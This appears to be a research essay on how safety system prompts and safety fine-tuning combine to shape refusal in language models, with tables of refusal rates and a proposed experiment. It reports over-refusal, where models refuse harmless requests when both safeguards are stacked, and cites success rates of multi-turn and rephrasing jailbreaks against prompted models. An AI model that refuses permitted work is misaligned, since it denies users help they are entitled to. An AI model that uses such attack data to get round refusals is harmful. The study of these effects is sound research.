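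They call a safety prompt combined with fine-tuning an "inter-mechanism" ensemble, which, confusingly, means that both methods have the *same* mechanism. They use "mechanism" to mean a pattern in refusal probabilities, which two methods could produce through unrelated internal states. The probabilities are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Across defences, refusal rates in this classification task had a rank correlation of 0.59 with refusal rates in ordinary answers.

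Long and colleagues used a safety prompt, called "Responsible", that told the model to examine the image for signs of harmful activity and to answer "I am sorry" if the content was unethical, illegal or dangerous. For safety training, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones. They tested the models on MM-SafetyBench and MOSSBench. The version of MM-SafetyBench they used moves the harmful words out of the question and into the image. MOSSBench includes harmful requests, in which the harm is easier to see, and benign requests that are meant to look risky.

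The paper gives the four refusal rates but does not calculate interactions. If the effects add in log-odds, the combined log-odds are those with the prompt plus those with training, minus those with neither. For the 7B model on harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, that is −1.99 − 1.39 + 2.75 = −0.63, or a refusal rate of 35 percent. The last two columns of the table give this prediction and the prediction for two independent routes to refusal. All figures in the table are percentages of requests refused.

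| Model and requests | Neither | Prompt | SFT | Both | Predicted if log-odds add | Predicted for separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MM-SafetyBench, harmful | 6 | 12 | 20 | 56 | 35 | 25 |
| 7B, MM-SafetyBench, benign | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 7B, MOSSBench, harmful | 14 | 32 | 50 | 61 | 74 | 60 |
| 7B, MOSSBench, benign | 3 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 16 | 13 |
| 13B, MM-SafetyBench, harmful | 10 | 18 | 13 | 35 | 23 | 21 |
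| 13B, MM-SafetyBench, benign | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 13B, MOSSBench, harmful | 30 | 47 | 49 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
| 13B, MOSSBench, benign | 4 | 8 | 12 | 38 | 22 | 16 |

With both the safety prompt and safety training, the 7B model refused 56 percent of harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, far more than the 35 percent expected if the two effects simply added together. It refused 61 percent of harmful MOSSBench requests, fewer than the expected 74 percent. It also refused 28 percent of benign MOSSBench requests, more than the expected 16 percent. This is a real drawback for developers, because neither safeguard alone made the 7B model refuse more than 12 percent of those benign requests. With both safeguards, the 13B model refused 38 percent of them.

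Rounding can't explain these gaps. The paper reports whole percentages, but even the least favourable rounding would only move the three predictions for the 7B model to 39, 73 and 21 percent. Sampling error is a bigger concern, since MOSSBench contributed 196 harmful and 240 benign requests. If the four conditions were independent samples, the gap on harmful MM-SafetyBench requests would be about 3.6 standard errors in the 7B model and 2.7 in the 13B model. The two MOSSBench gaps in the 7B model would be 1.9 and 1.3 standard errors, so they could be partly or wholly noise.

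### Why the mixed signs do not identify a mechanism

Taken at face value, the 7B model's results point to different mechanisms on different benchmarks, even though the weights and the prompt were the same in both tests. A combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects would be expected if training strengthens the readout. The shortfall on harmful MOSSBench requests is consistent with a capped direction, and it matches the prediction for separate routes almost exactly.

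A single shared direction with a linear readout could produce both results if the averages combine unlike requests. Suppose the 7B model always refuses 4.7 percent of the harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, and the rest all start equally far from refusal. Matching the first three rates then requires the prompt to add about 1.8 log-odds on the remaining requests and training to add about 2.6. If those effects add exactly, the combined rate is 56 percent, as observed. On MOSSBench, suppose a third of the harmful requests start so far from refusal that even both safeguards together have no visible effect on them. Exact additivity on the other two thirds then gives 61 percent, also as observed. Because both shares were chosen to fit the data, these matches aren't evidence for a shared direction, but they do show that the data can't exclude one.

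The scoring may have created some of the apparent synergy. Long and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I am sorry", and their safety prompt told the model to use that phrase. They say their safety training examples focus more on discussing safety than on rejecting requests. A fine-tuned model might therefore warn about a danger without using a stock phrase, and its answer would be counted as compliance. Adding the prompt could then raise the measured refusal rate with little change in the model's willingness to help.

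Another possible explanation is the content of the prompt. On MM-SafetyBench, a model has to detect harmful words in an image before it has reason to refuse, and the prompt instructs it to look for them. Fine-tuning may make it more likely to refuse once it has detected them. If both steps are necessary, the two safeguards together would raise refusal rates much more than either would alone. On MOSSBench, where the harm is easier to see, the instruction to look would matter less. This explanation seems plausible, but nobody has tested it in these models.

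The sign of the interaction also depends on the prompt. Long and colleagues tested a second prompt, "Demonstration", which contains six example exchanges, three of them refusals. On harmful MOSSBench requests in the 13B model, "Responsible" with SFT reached 74 percent, above the additive prediction of 67 percent, while "Demonstration" with SFT reached 67 percent, below the predicted 71 percent.

Combining the two prompts with each other gives a useful comparison, because they presumably work in similar ways. Here the combined refusal rate on harmful requests was below the additive prediction in all four cases:

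| Model and benchmark | Both prompts | Predicted if log-odds add |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, MM-SafetyBench | 18 | 27 |
| 7B, MOSSBench | 40 | 63 |
| 13B, MM-SafetyBench | 29 | 40 |
| 13B, MOSSBench | 58 | 69 |

The "Responsible" prompt with SFT exceeded its prediction in three of the same four cases. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have an effect that more prompt text does not. This is the study's most suggestive result, but it doesn't require a separate refusal direction, since fine-tuning could strengthen the readout of the direction that the prompt uses. Prompts can also interfere with each other. Adding a detailed safety policy to the "Responsible" prompt lowered the 7B model's refusal of harmful MOSSBench requests from 32 to 27 percent.

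It is also unclear how far these results apply to newer models, since LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and refused only 6 to 30 percent of the harmful requests without a defence. The results also depend heavily on the training data. When Long and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on VLGuard, a dataset that emphasises rejection, without any general examples, it refused every harmful MM-SafetyBench request and 91 percent of the benign ones, leaving almost no room for a safety prompt to increase refusals.

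### Training as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues found much better agreement with additivity in their persona study, where an added direction shifted the model's prior and examples in the context supplied evidence. Their formula also predicts the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

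If the prior log-odds b are −4 with no added direction, and γ and α are both 0.5, the crossover comes at (4 / 0.5)² = 64 examples. Adding a direction that raises b by 2 halves its distance from zero and moves the crossover to (2 / 0.5)² = 16 examples, a quarter as many. Across the conditions tested, predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

Applying the same account to refusal is an extrapolation. Safety training would set the prior and the safety prompt would supply the evidence, so a prompt would add the same log-odds before and after training, even where the refusal rate could no longer rise. But Bigelow and colleagues changed the prior by adding a vector to the activations, and training can change a model in many other ways, including how strongly it responds to instructions. A safety prompt is also an instruction, with no obvious equivalent of the number of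 examples.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Bigelow and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and read the probabilities of the two answers from the model, which avoids the problem of stock phrases, while Long and colleagues counted phrases in free text. The LLaVA results therefore don't refute additivity for refusal, nor do the persona results establish it. Additivity also requires the added direction to have a regular effect, and Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering on behaviour in some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct.

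### Safety prompts on newer trained models

Developers of frontier models combine safety prompts with safety training, but they seldom publish the rates needed to separate the effects of the two. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that, on top of safety training, including a basic refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" the rate at which Grok 4 answers harmful queries. With its safeguards in place, the model answered 0 percent of them in ordinary use and at most 1 percent under jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the rate was 14 percent. The card gives no rates for the model without the prompt, so the size of the prompt's effect is unknown.

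If the reduction was as large as xAI suggests, Grok 4's safety training must have left considerable room for improvement. xAI attributes the effect to the model reasoning explicitly about the policy, and says this also limited refusals to requests with clear harmful intent. That would be a harm-specific effect, unlike the general shift in most other studies, but the card reports no refusal rates for harmless requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) makes the same claims about a later model. By the time of xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model refused almost all harmful chat requests even under attack, so such requests would now be a poor test of what a prompt adds.

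Academic work has a similar gap. *MedConstBench* (2026), which compares ethical policies placed in the system prompts of medical assistants, notes that researchers rarely treat such a policy as a controlled variable. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) added written principles to the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and cautions that the results may underestimate their effect, because the model already had some alignment training. *Reflect* (2026) found that already tuned models followed written principles better when they had the principles in context and then criticised and revised their own answers, even when the principles were quite unlike those their training had emphasised. A prompt may therefore add most for principles that training has barely covered, although neither of the last two studies was mainly about refusal.

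In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that had already been through extensive post-training, either a short safety prompt or a 4,896-word abridgement of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Four single-turn jailbreaks succeeded 24 to 56 percent of the time without a prompt, 1 to 36 percent with the safety prompt and 3 to 24 percent with the constitution. Refusal of harmless requests on XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions with alarming wording, rose from 5 percent without a prompt to about 10 percent with the safety prompt and about 13 percent with the constitution.

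Neither prompt seemed to give developers much protection against attacks that build up over several turns. One of these, Crescendo, succeeded 99.2 percent of the time without a prompt and 96.0 percent with the safety prompt. But so close to 100 percent, a drop of 3 points can be a large change in log-odds. The log-odds of resisting Crescendo rose by 1.6, compared with 1.4 for a jailbreak that rephrases requests in the past tense, where success fell by 24 points. The Crescendo estimate is imprecise, with a margin of 2.6 points either way, and vague answers counted as resistance just as refusals did. Even so, the small change in the success rate doesn't show that the prompt had a small effect inside the model.

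Safety prompts also became less effective when Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the prompt and a jailbreak, and eventually the model did worse with the prompts than without them. Interventions applied at every token kept working. A prompt and training might therefore have additive effects in a short conversation, while the prompt contributes nothing in a long one.

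Lowet and Kurzeja also turned the same constitution into training data by having another model write about 18,000 documents that illustrate its principles. They then trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, on these documents. The adapters lowered the success rate of ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, by 15 to 22 points, while the constitution prompt lowered it by about 3. The same principles can evidently have quite different effects when trained into the weights than when given in the prompt. In a related version that changed activations instead of weights, the learned directions were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, though the two might still converge in later layers.

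Lowet and Kurzeja did not report combining the adapters with either prompt. They also left open how the adapters would interact with constitutional training of the whole model, but they suspect the adapters would add less to a model that had already received more of that training. A test for this saturation between two kinds of training would also be informative about prompts.

### Over-refusal after stacking

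When a trained model already refuses nearly every harmful request, the only visible effect of adding a safety prompt is often over-refusal. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found this in Qwen3-8B, which refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt. Prompts that put safety ahead of helpfulness made it refuse more harmless requests that looked risky. Even the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" did not make it refuse all of them.

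Prompts meant to reduce over-refusal can increase it. Qi and colleagues tested one from earlier work, and average refusal of harmless requests rose from 33 to 46 percent in Llama 3 and from 15 to 23 percent in Qwen3. In Gemma 2 it fell from 41 to 40 percent. One possible reason for the increases is that any discussion of safety in the prompt makes a trained model more likely to refuse, whatever the instruction says, but Qi and colleagues did not test this.

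Qi and colleagues' decoding method includes a step that could help with ceiling effects. It subtracts the model's token scores without the prompt from its scores with the prompt. The differences show how much the prompt shifts the log-odds of one token over another, even if the model refuses every request. Qi and colleagues used these differences to adjust the model's answers, but did not compare the differences before and after safety training.

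Safety training also causes over-refusal on its own. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals raised the defence success rate above 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, but the models then refused more than 20 percent of harmless requests that looked toxic. The paper attributes this to a side effect of training, in which training on one request also changes the response to others that the model represents similarly.

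A developer who measures each safeguard separately can underestimate how often a model will refuse harmless requests when both are used. Suppose a safety prompt adds 1.4 to the log-odds of refusal for every request, as it may have done in CodeLlama. If a model refuses 5 percent of harmless requests that look risky, the prompt would raise that rate to about 18 percent. If the model already refuses 20 percent after safety training, the prompt would raise the rate to 50 percent.

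## One experiment that would separate the hypotheses

Long and colleagues counted refusals with and without each safeguard but did not intervene on activations, while *Risk and Refusal* intervened on activations but did not vary the training. One experiment could vary the training and intervene on activations. Researchers would give the same requests to two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, each under a neutral prompt and a safety prompt. They would record refusals and activations in all four conditions, then repeat the measurements with the shared part of the activations held fixed.

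The closest published design tests refusal of unanswerable questions rather than harmful ones. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models questions that the accompanying image could not answer. They tested models with and without fine-tuning to decline such questions, and with and without an instruction to refuse when evidence is lacking, which gives the four conditions. They also steered activations along a refusal direction, but only in models without this fine-tuning, so their design can't show whether the instruction and the fine-tuning act on the same direction.

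### Checkpoints that differ in safety data

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version would mix the effects of safety training with those of the rest of chat training. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) has published a better pair. *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT* is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B with what its model card calls limited safety training. *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data* is, as its name indicates, a counterpart trained without the safety examples.

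Both are chat models, so researchers can give them the same template and avoid a problem Nakamura found when comparing base and chat models. In that comparison, mismatched templates made the training shift appear to occupy 2.0 to 3.9 times as many directions.

The pair still has weaknesses. Leaving out the safety examples also shortens the training, unless Ai2 replaced them with something else. The model without safety data may also have learned some refusals from pretraining or from its other fine-tuning examples, so the comparison measures only what the safety examples add, which may be less than the model's whole tendency to refuse. Ai2 has released its training recipe, so researchers could train a third version with unrelated examples in place of the safety ones. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because collecting more responses from one pair of models can't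 show whether another training run would give the same result.

Supervised fine-tuning seems a reasonable stage to start with. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported informally that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautioned against extending this to other model families.

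Released checkpoints are a poor substitute for models given graded amounts of safety training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, another open model from Ai2. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0 percent in the base model to 3.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning in the Instruct branch. It then rose with preference optimisation and ended at 3.9 percent after reinforcement learning. The stages also differ in much besides safety. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct branch starts from a checkpoint that Ai2 had already fine-tuned to reason at length.

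Researchers could repeat the experiment in other model families using the models released with *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. These were fine-tuned from base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in most cases on 16,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 safety examples. The comparison models are missing, but researchers could train them on the ordinary examples alone.

### Graded training and graded prompts

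Researchers can vary the amount of safety training by changing the number of safety examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 examples. When the example answers consisted only of a refusal statement, 256 examples were enough for the model to refuse 97 percent of one set of harmful requests. Refusal of harmless but alarming requests rose with each doubling, from 52 percent to 68, 76 and 84 percent, which is an increase of 0.4 to 0.7 in log-odds each time. The lightest training in the proposed experiment should therefore use far fewer than 256 examples, because otherwise refusal of harmful requests will start too close to 100 percent to show much increase.

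The wording of the example answers also matters. When the answers gave only a reason for refusing, the refusal rate on the same harmless requests stayed between 25 and 29 percent with up to 1,024 examples. The experiment should therefore keep the wording the same however many examples it uses.

Prompt strength is harder to grade, and a longer prompt isn't always a stronger one. *OffTopicEval* (2025) built up a system prompt one paragraph at a time and measured how often models refused off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate rose from 18 percent with one paragraph to 75 percent with six, then fell to 71 percent with eight. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* instead varied how specific the instruction was, and used three versions of every prompt. Several versions at each strength would help separate the effect of strength from the effect of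 particular words.

### The neutral prompt and the requests

The neutral prompt should have the same number of tokens as the safety prompt, and the same wording except for the instruction about harm. If the safety prompt asks the model to be helpful, the neutral prompt should too. Ai2's default prompt would be unsuitable because it describes the model as "helpful and harmless". *RefusalBench* (2026) includes a variation with no system prompt. This would be a useful extra condition, but it changes the length of the input, and some chat templates insert a default prompt when none is given.

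The instruction should stay in the same position throughout the experiment, because its position can affect how much it raises refusal. Suresh and colleagues tested an instruction to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. In InternVL3-8B, it raised refusal by 38.9 percentage points when it came before the question and 30.8 when it came after. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the increases were 30.3 points before the question and 45.2 after.

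The harmful requests should be borderline ones that the model sometimes refuses, with similar harmless requests as controls. The harmful requests could come from the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, these jailbreaks succeeded 55.5 percent of the time against base Llama and 47.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, so neither rate was close to 0 or 100 percent. Those rates are based on unsafe answers rather than missing refusals, so a pilot study would still have to measure how often the model refuses.

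Researchers should select requests using one set of responses and measure the interaction using another. If they keep every request that the untrained model refused 5 times out of 10, some will have a true refusal rate of 30 or 70 percent and will have reached 5 by chance. In new responses, the refusal rates for these requests will move back toward their true values, which can look like an effect of the experiment. Selecting requests by their average refusal rate across all four conditions, rather than their rate in one, also makes this error less likely to affect one condition more than the others.

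### The interaction and its precision

Let L be the log-odds of refusal, with the first digit showing whether the model has had safety training and the second whether it has the safety prompt. The interaction is

I = L11 − L10 − L01 + L00

For a refusal rate R and n independent responses, the standard error of one condition's log-odds is about 1 / √(n × R × (1 − R)). At a rate of 50 percent this is 2/√n, and combining four such conditions gives

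standard error of I ≈ √(4/n + 4/n + 4/n + 4/n) = 4/√n

With 400 responses per condition, the standard error is 0.2. The experiment would then have 80 percent power to detect an interaction of about 0.56 (2.8 standard errors) at the 5 percent significance level.

The four conditions can't all have refusal rates of 50 percent if the safeguards work. In the earlier example with a baseline of −2.5, where the prompt adds 2 log-odds and training adds 3, the refusal rates were 7.6, 37.8, 62.2 and 92.4 percent. At those rates, the standard error with 400 responses per condition is about 0.30, and the smallest interaction the experiment could reliably detect is 0.85. Lowering that to the earlier figure of 0.56 would take about 930 responses per condition.

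Even a sample of 400 would separate some of the accounts. At this baseline, a linear shared direction predicts an interaction of 0, a strengthened readout predicts +2, a cap of 3.5 predicts −1.5, and two independent routes predict −1.4. The last two predictions are too close for any realistic sample to distinguish by the interaction alone, so the experiment also needs measurements from inside the model.

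These calculations assume independent responses, and repeated responses to one request are not independent. If a model always refuses one request and always answers another, ten responses to each carry no more information than one. Using the same requests in all four conditions cancels much of this difference between requests, but the interaction itself may also vary from request to request. With N requests, m responses to each in every condition, and a standard deviation of s between the requests' true interactions, the formula becomes roughly

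standard error of I ≈ √(s²/N + 16/(N × m))

If s is 1, the standard error is 0.21 with 400 requests and one response to each, and 0.25 with 40 requests and ten responses to each. With only 40 requests, the standard error can't fall below 0.16, however many responses the researchers collect.

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) shows how to analyse such data. It fitted a logistic regression with interaction terms and clustered the standard errors by item. It coded each factor as −1 or +1, which makes the interaction coefficient a quarter of I. Clustering corrects the standard errors but leaves the estimate unchanged, so averaging over unlike requests would still distort it. Giving each request its own baseline in the regression would reduce that distortion.

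Analysing individual requests can also reveal changes that don't show up in the overall refusal rate. When Suresh and colleagues moved a safety instruction from before the question to after it, Qwen's overall refusal rate changed by only 0.8 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and refusing on 14.8 percent of the questions.

### The same contrast inside the model

Researchers can calculate the same contrast for p, the average projection on the refusal direction:

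projection interaction = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

The projections for all four conditions should use one fixed direction computed from a separate set of requests, and the analysis should be repeated with a direction from the other checkpoint. With the cap of 3.5 from the earlier example, the projection interaction is −1.5. A shortfall in projection is much better evidence of saturation than a shortfall in refusal rate, because a projection has no ceiling at 100 percent.

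The graded conditions allow a further test. If both safeguards act only by raising this projection, and training does not change the readout, any two conditions with the same projection should have the same refusal rate. Suppose a weak prompt and light training each raise the projection by 1, while a strong prompt and full training each raise it by 2. A weak prompt with full training and a strong prompt with light training then both raise it by 3. If the fully trained model still refuses more often, training must have changed the readout or added refusals by another route. Equal rates remain equal on any scale, so this test avoids the problem that Loftus raised about interactions. It works best on individual requests, because two conditions can have the same average projection but different distributions across requests.

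### Holding the shared component fixed

Researchers would then remove what the two safeguards have in common and measure I again. On half of the requests, they would calculate the prompt shift in the untrained model and the training shift under the neutral prompt. They could treat the direction halfway between the two shifts as the shared component, as *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* did for two reasons for refusing, provided that changing it affects refusal. On the other half of the requests, they would hold every activation's projection on that direction at its value with neither safeguard. They would also need to repeat the intervention with random directions and check whether later layers rebuild the shift.

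The separate effects of the prompt (L01 − L00) and of training (L10 − L00) are more informative about the removal than the interaction, I, because both disappear if they act through the removed direction. The interaction alone can't show this, since with a linear shared direction it is 0 both before and after the removal.

Removing one direction may not be enough, especially in Llama models such as Ai2's pair. Nakamura tested causation by removing the three largest directions of the training shift. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 99 to 0 percent in Gemma and from 96 to 54 percent in Qwen, but only from 97 to 80 percent in Llama. Removing only the second-largest direction in Llama had almost no effect. Researchers should therefore choose directions by their effect on refusal, and report how the result changes as they remove more of them.

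The safety examples may also influence this result. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that when the example refusals had more varied openings, a small OLMo model's refusal tended to depend less on any single direction. An effect that survives the removal of one direction could therefore reflect varied wording in the training data rather than separate mechanisms for the prompt and training.

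### A model trained on its own prompted answers

A positive control should be a case where prompt and training have as much in common as possible. Context distillation provides one. It trains a model without a prompt to reproduce the answers it gives with one, by minimising

loss = KL(original model with the prompt ‖ new model without the prompt)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed the method and used it with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. For this experiment, researchers would distil the safety prompt into Ai2's model without safety data. If they then found no shared component between the prompt and the distilled weights, their method would probably be too insensitive to find one in ordinary safety training. The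 control isn't perfect, because distillation matches answers and could in principle reach them through different activations.

Giving a distilled model its prompt again can change its behavior, but published results differ on how. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that it often strengthened the prompt's effect. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that restoring the prompt or other context lowered accuracy and overturned many correct answers in 8 of 14 set-ups, though it still helped in some of the others.

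One of the tasks that Wang, Chen and colleagues used was classifying harmful content, which is related to refusal but not the same. Their accuracy figures for this task can be turned into an interaction in log-odds:

| Model | Before distillation, without and with prompt | After distillation, without and with prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1%, 77.5% | 75.3%, 74.2% | −0.24 |
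| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8%, 74.1% | 73.8%, 77.5% | −0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9%, 75.7% | 73.3%, 72.2% | −0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3%, 79.9% | 78.5%, 78.2% | −0.05 |

All four values are negative, as expected if the prompt has less left to add after distillation. But the test had only 498 items and each model was trained only once, so the individual values are uncertain. *Prompt Baking* also makes it unsafe to assume that the value for a safety prompt would be negative. We should therefore judge the positive control mainly by whether the method finds a shared component, and use its interaction as a reference for comparison with ordinary safety training.

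The interaction is more predictable for a variant from *When Context Returns*, which adds a loss term that trains the model to give the same answers with and without the prompt. If this works for refusal, the prompt has no effect after training, and the interaction, I, should equal the negative of the prompt's effect before training. This would check whether the experiment can measure a known interaction, but it wouldn't show that ordinary training produces one.

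Distillation can also produce part of an ethical instruction's effect, which is useful because nobody can define half of such an instruction. Bhargava and colleagues got partial effects by stopping training early. When the prompt was an instruction to be always sad, negative sentiment rose smoothly during training from its unprompted level to its prompted level. Stopping at several points would give graded amounts of training with the same content as the safety prompt.

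### A formatting prompt as the negative control

For the negative control, researchers would replace the safety prompt with one of equal length about formatting, such as an instruction to answer in numbered lists. Unlike the neutral prompt, this one gives the model an instruction to follow, but it gives the model no reason to refuse more often. If the formatting prompt shares as much with safety training as the safety prompt does, the shared component probably reflects instruction-following or some other general change.

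The formatting prompt's effect on refusal may not be exactly zero. Suresh and colleagues tested a deliberately mismatched instruction, which told models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, yet refusal in InternVL3-2B rose by 10 to 13 points. In the two larger models, the change ranged from −2.3 to +6.3 points. The experiment should therefore measure how much more the safety prompt changes refusal than the formatting prompt does.

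### Reading the results

The table lists patterns of results and the accounts they support. In the third column, researchers hold the shared projection at the value it has without a safety prompt or safety training.

| Interaction in log-odds | Projection on the shared direction | Separate effects with the projection held fixed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Both safeguards raise it, and the increases add | Both disappear | Shared direction, linear readout |
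| Negative | Both raise it, but by less together than the sum | Both disappear | Shared direction that saturates |
| Negative | Both raise it, and the increases add | Both disappear | Shared direction, with saturation in later layers |
| Any value | Both raise it | Both shrink, but neither disappears | Partly shared mechanism |
| Negative | Only one safeguard raises it | That safeguard's effect disappears and the other's remains | Separate routes |
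| Positive | Only the prompt raises it, by the same amount before and after training | The prompt's effect disappears and training's remains | Training strengthened the readout |
| Near 0 | Only the prompt raises it | The prompt's effect disappears and training's remains | Undecided: training made the readout quicker to refuse, or acts along another direction |
| Any value | Both raise it | Neither changes | Undecided: wrong direction or layer, or a backup took over |
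| Too imprecise, or rates near 0 or 100 percent | Any pattern | Any pattern | Undecided |

Showing that the interaction is near 0 requires a narrow confidence interval, not just a failure to detect an interaction. With a standard error of 0.30, an estimate of 0 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.6. That excludes the −1.4, −1.5 and +2 that the other accounts predict in the example, but not the smaller interactions that a weak cap or a slightly stronger readout would produce.

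If only the prompt raises the projection, training may still have strengthened the readout, meaning how strongly later layers respond to the direction. Adding the same amount of the direction to both checkpoints' activations can test this. If the pattern in any row appears equally with the formatting control prompt, it is not evidence about refusal.

### Constitutional training

Ordinary safety training examples differ from a safety prompt in content as well as in how they reach the model. Researchers could reduce the difference in content by training a third checkpoint on a written constitution and using the same text as a prompt. They could then compare the shifts produced by the training and the prompt.

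A constitution is usually meant to change more than refusals, so counting refusals would miss part of its effect. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 borderline requests and fully answers 80. After constitutional training, it still refuses 20 but gives safe partial help with 50 and fully answers 30. The log-odds of refusal are the same, although the model now handles half of the requests differently.

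*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* sorted responses into six kinds, including refusal, full compliance, safe help and requests for clarification. Its judge was given only the response, so the system prompt could not bias its labels. Researchers could use similar labels and calculate a separate interaction for each outcome, such as the log-odds of safe help against full compliance. They would also need a label for mixed responses, because fine-tuning in Suresh and colleagues' study sometimes produced responses that contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer.

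The internal comparison also needs to separate refusal from the constitution's other effects. Training on a constitution that asks for honesty and a considerate tone could shift activations in some of the same ways as prompting with it, even if the two produce refusals differently. Holding only the refusal direction fixed would test whether they share a mechanism for refusing. Repeating the test with a direction for safe help would show whether any sharing extends beyond refusal.
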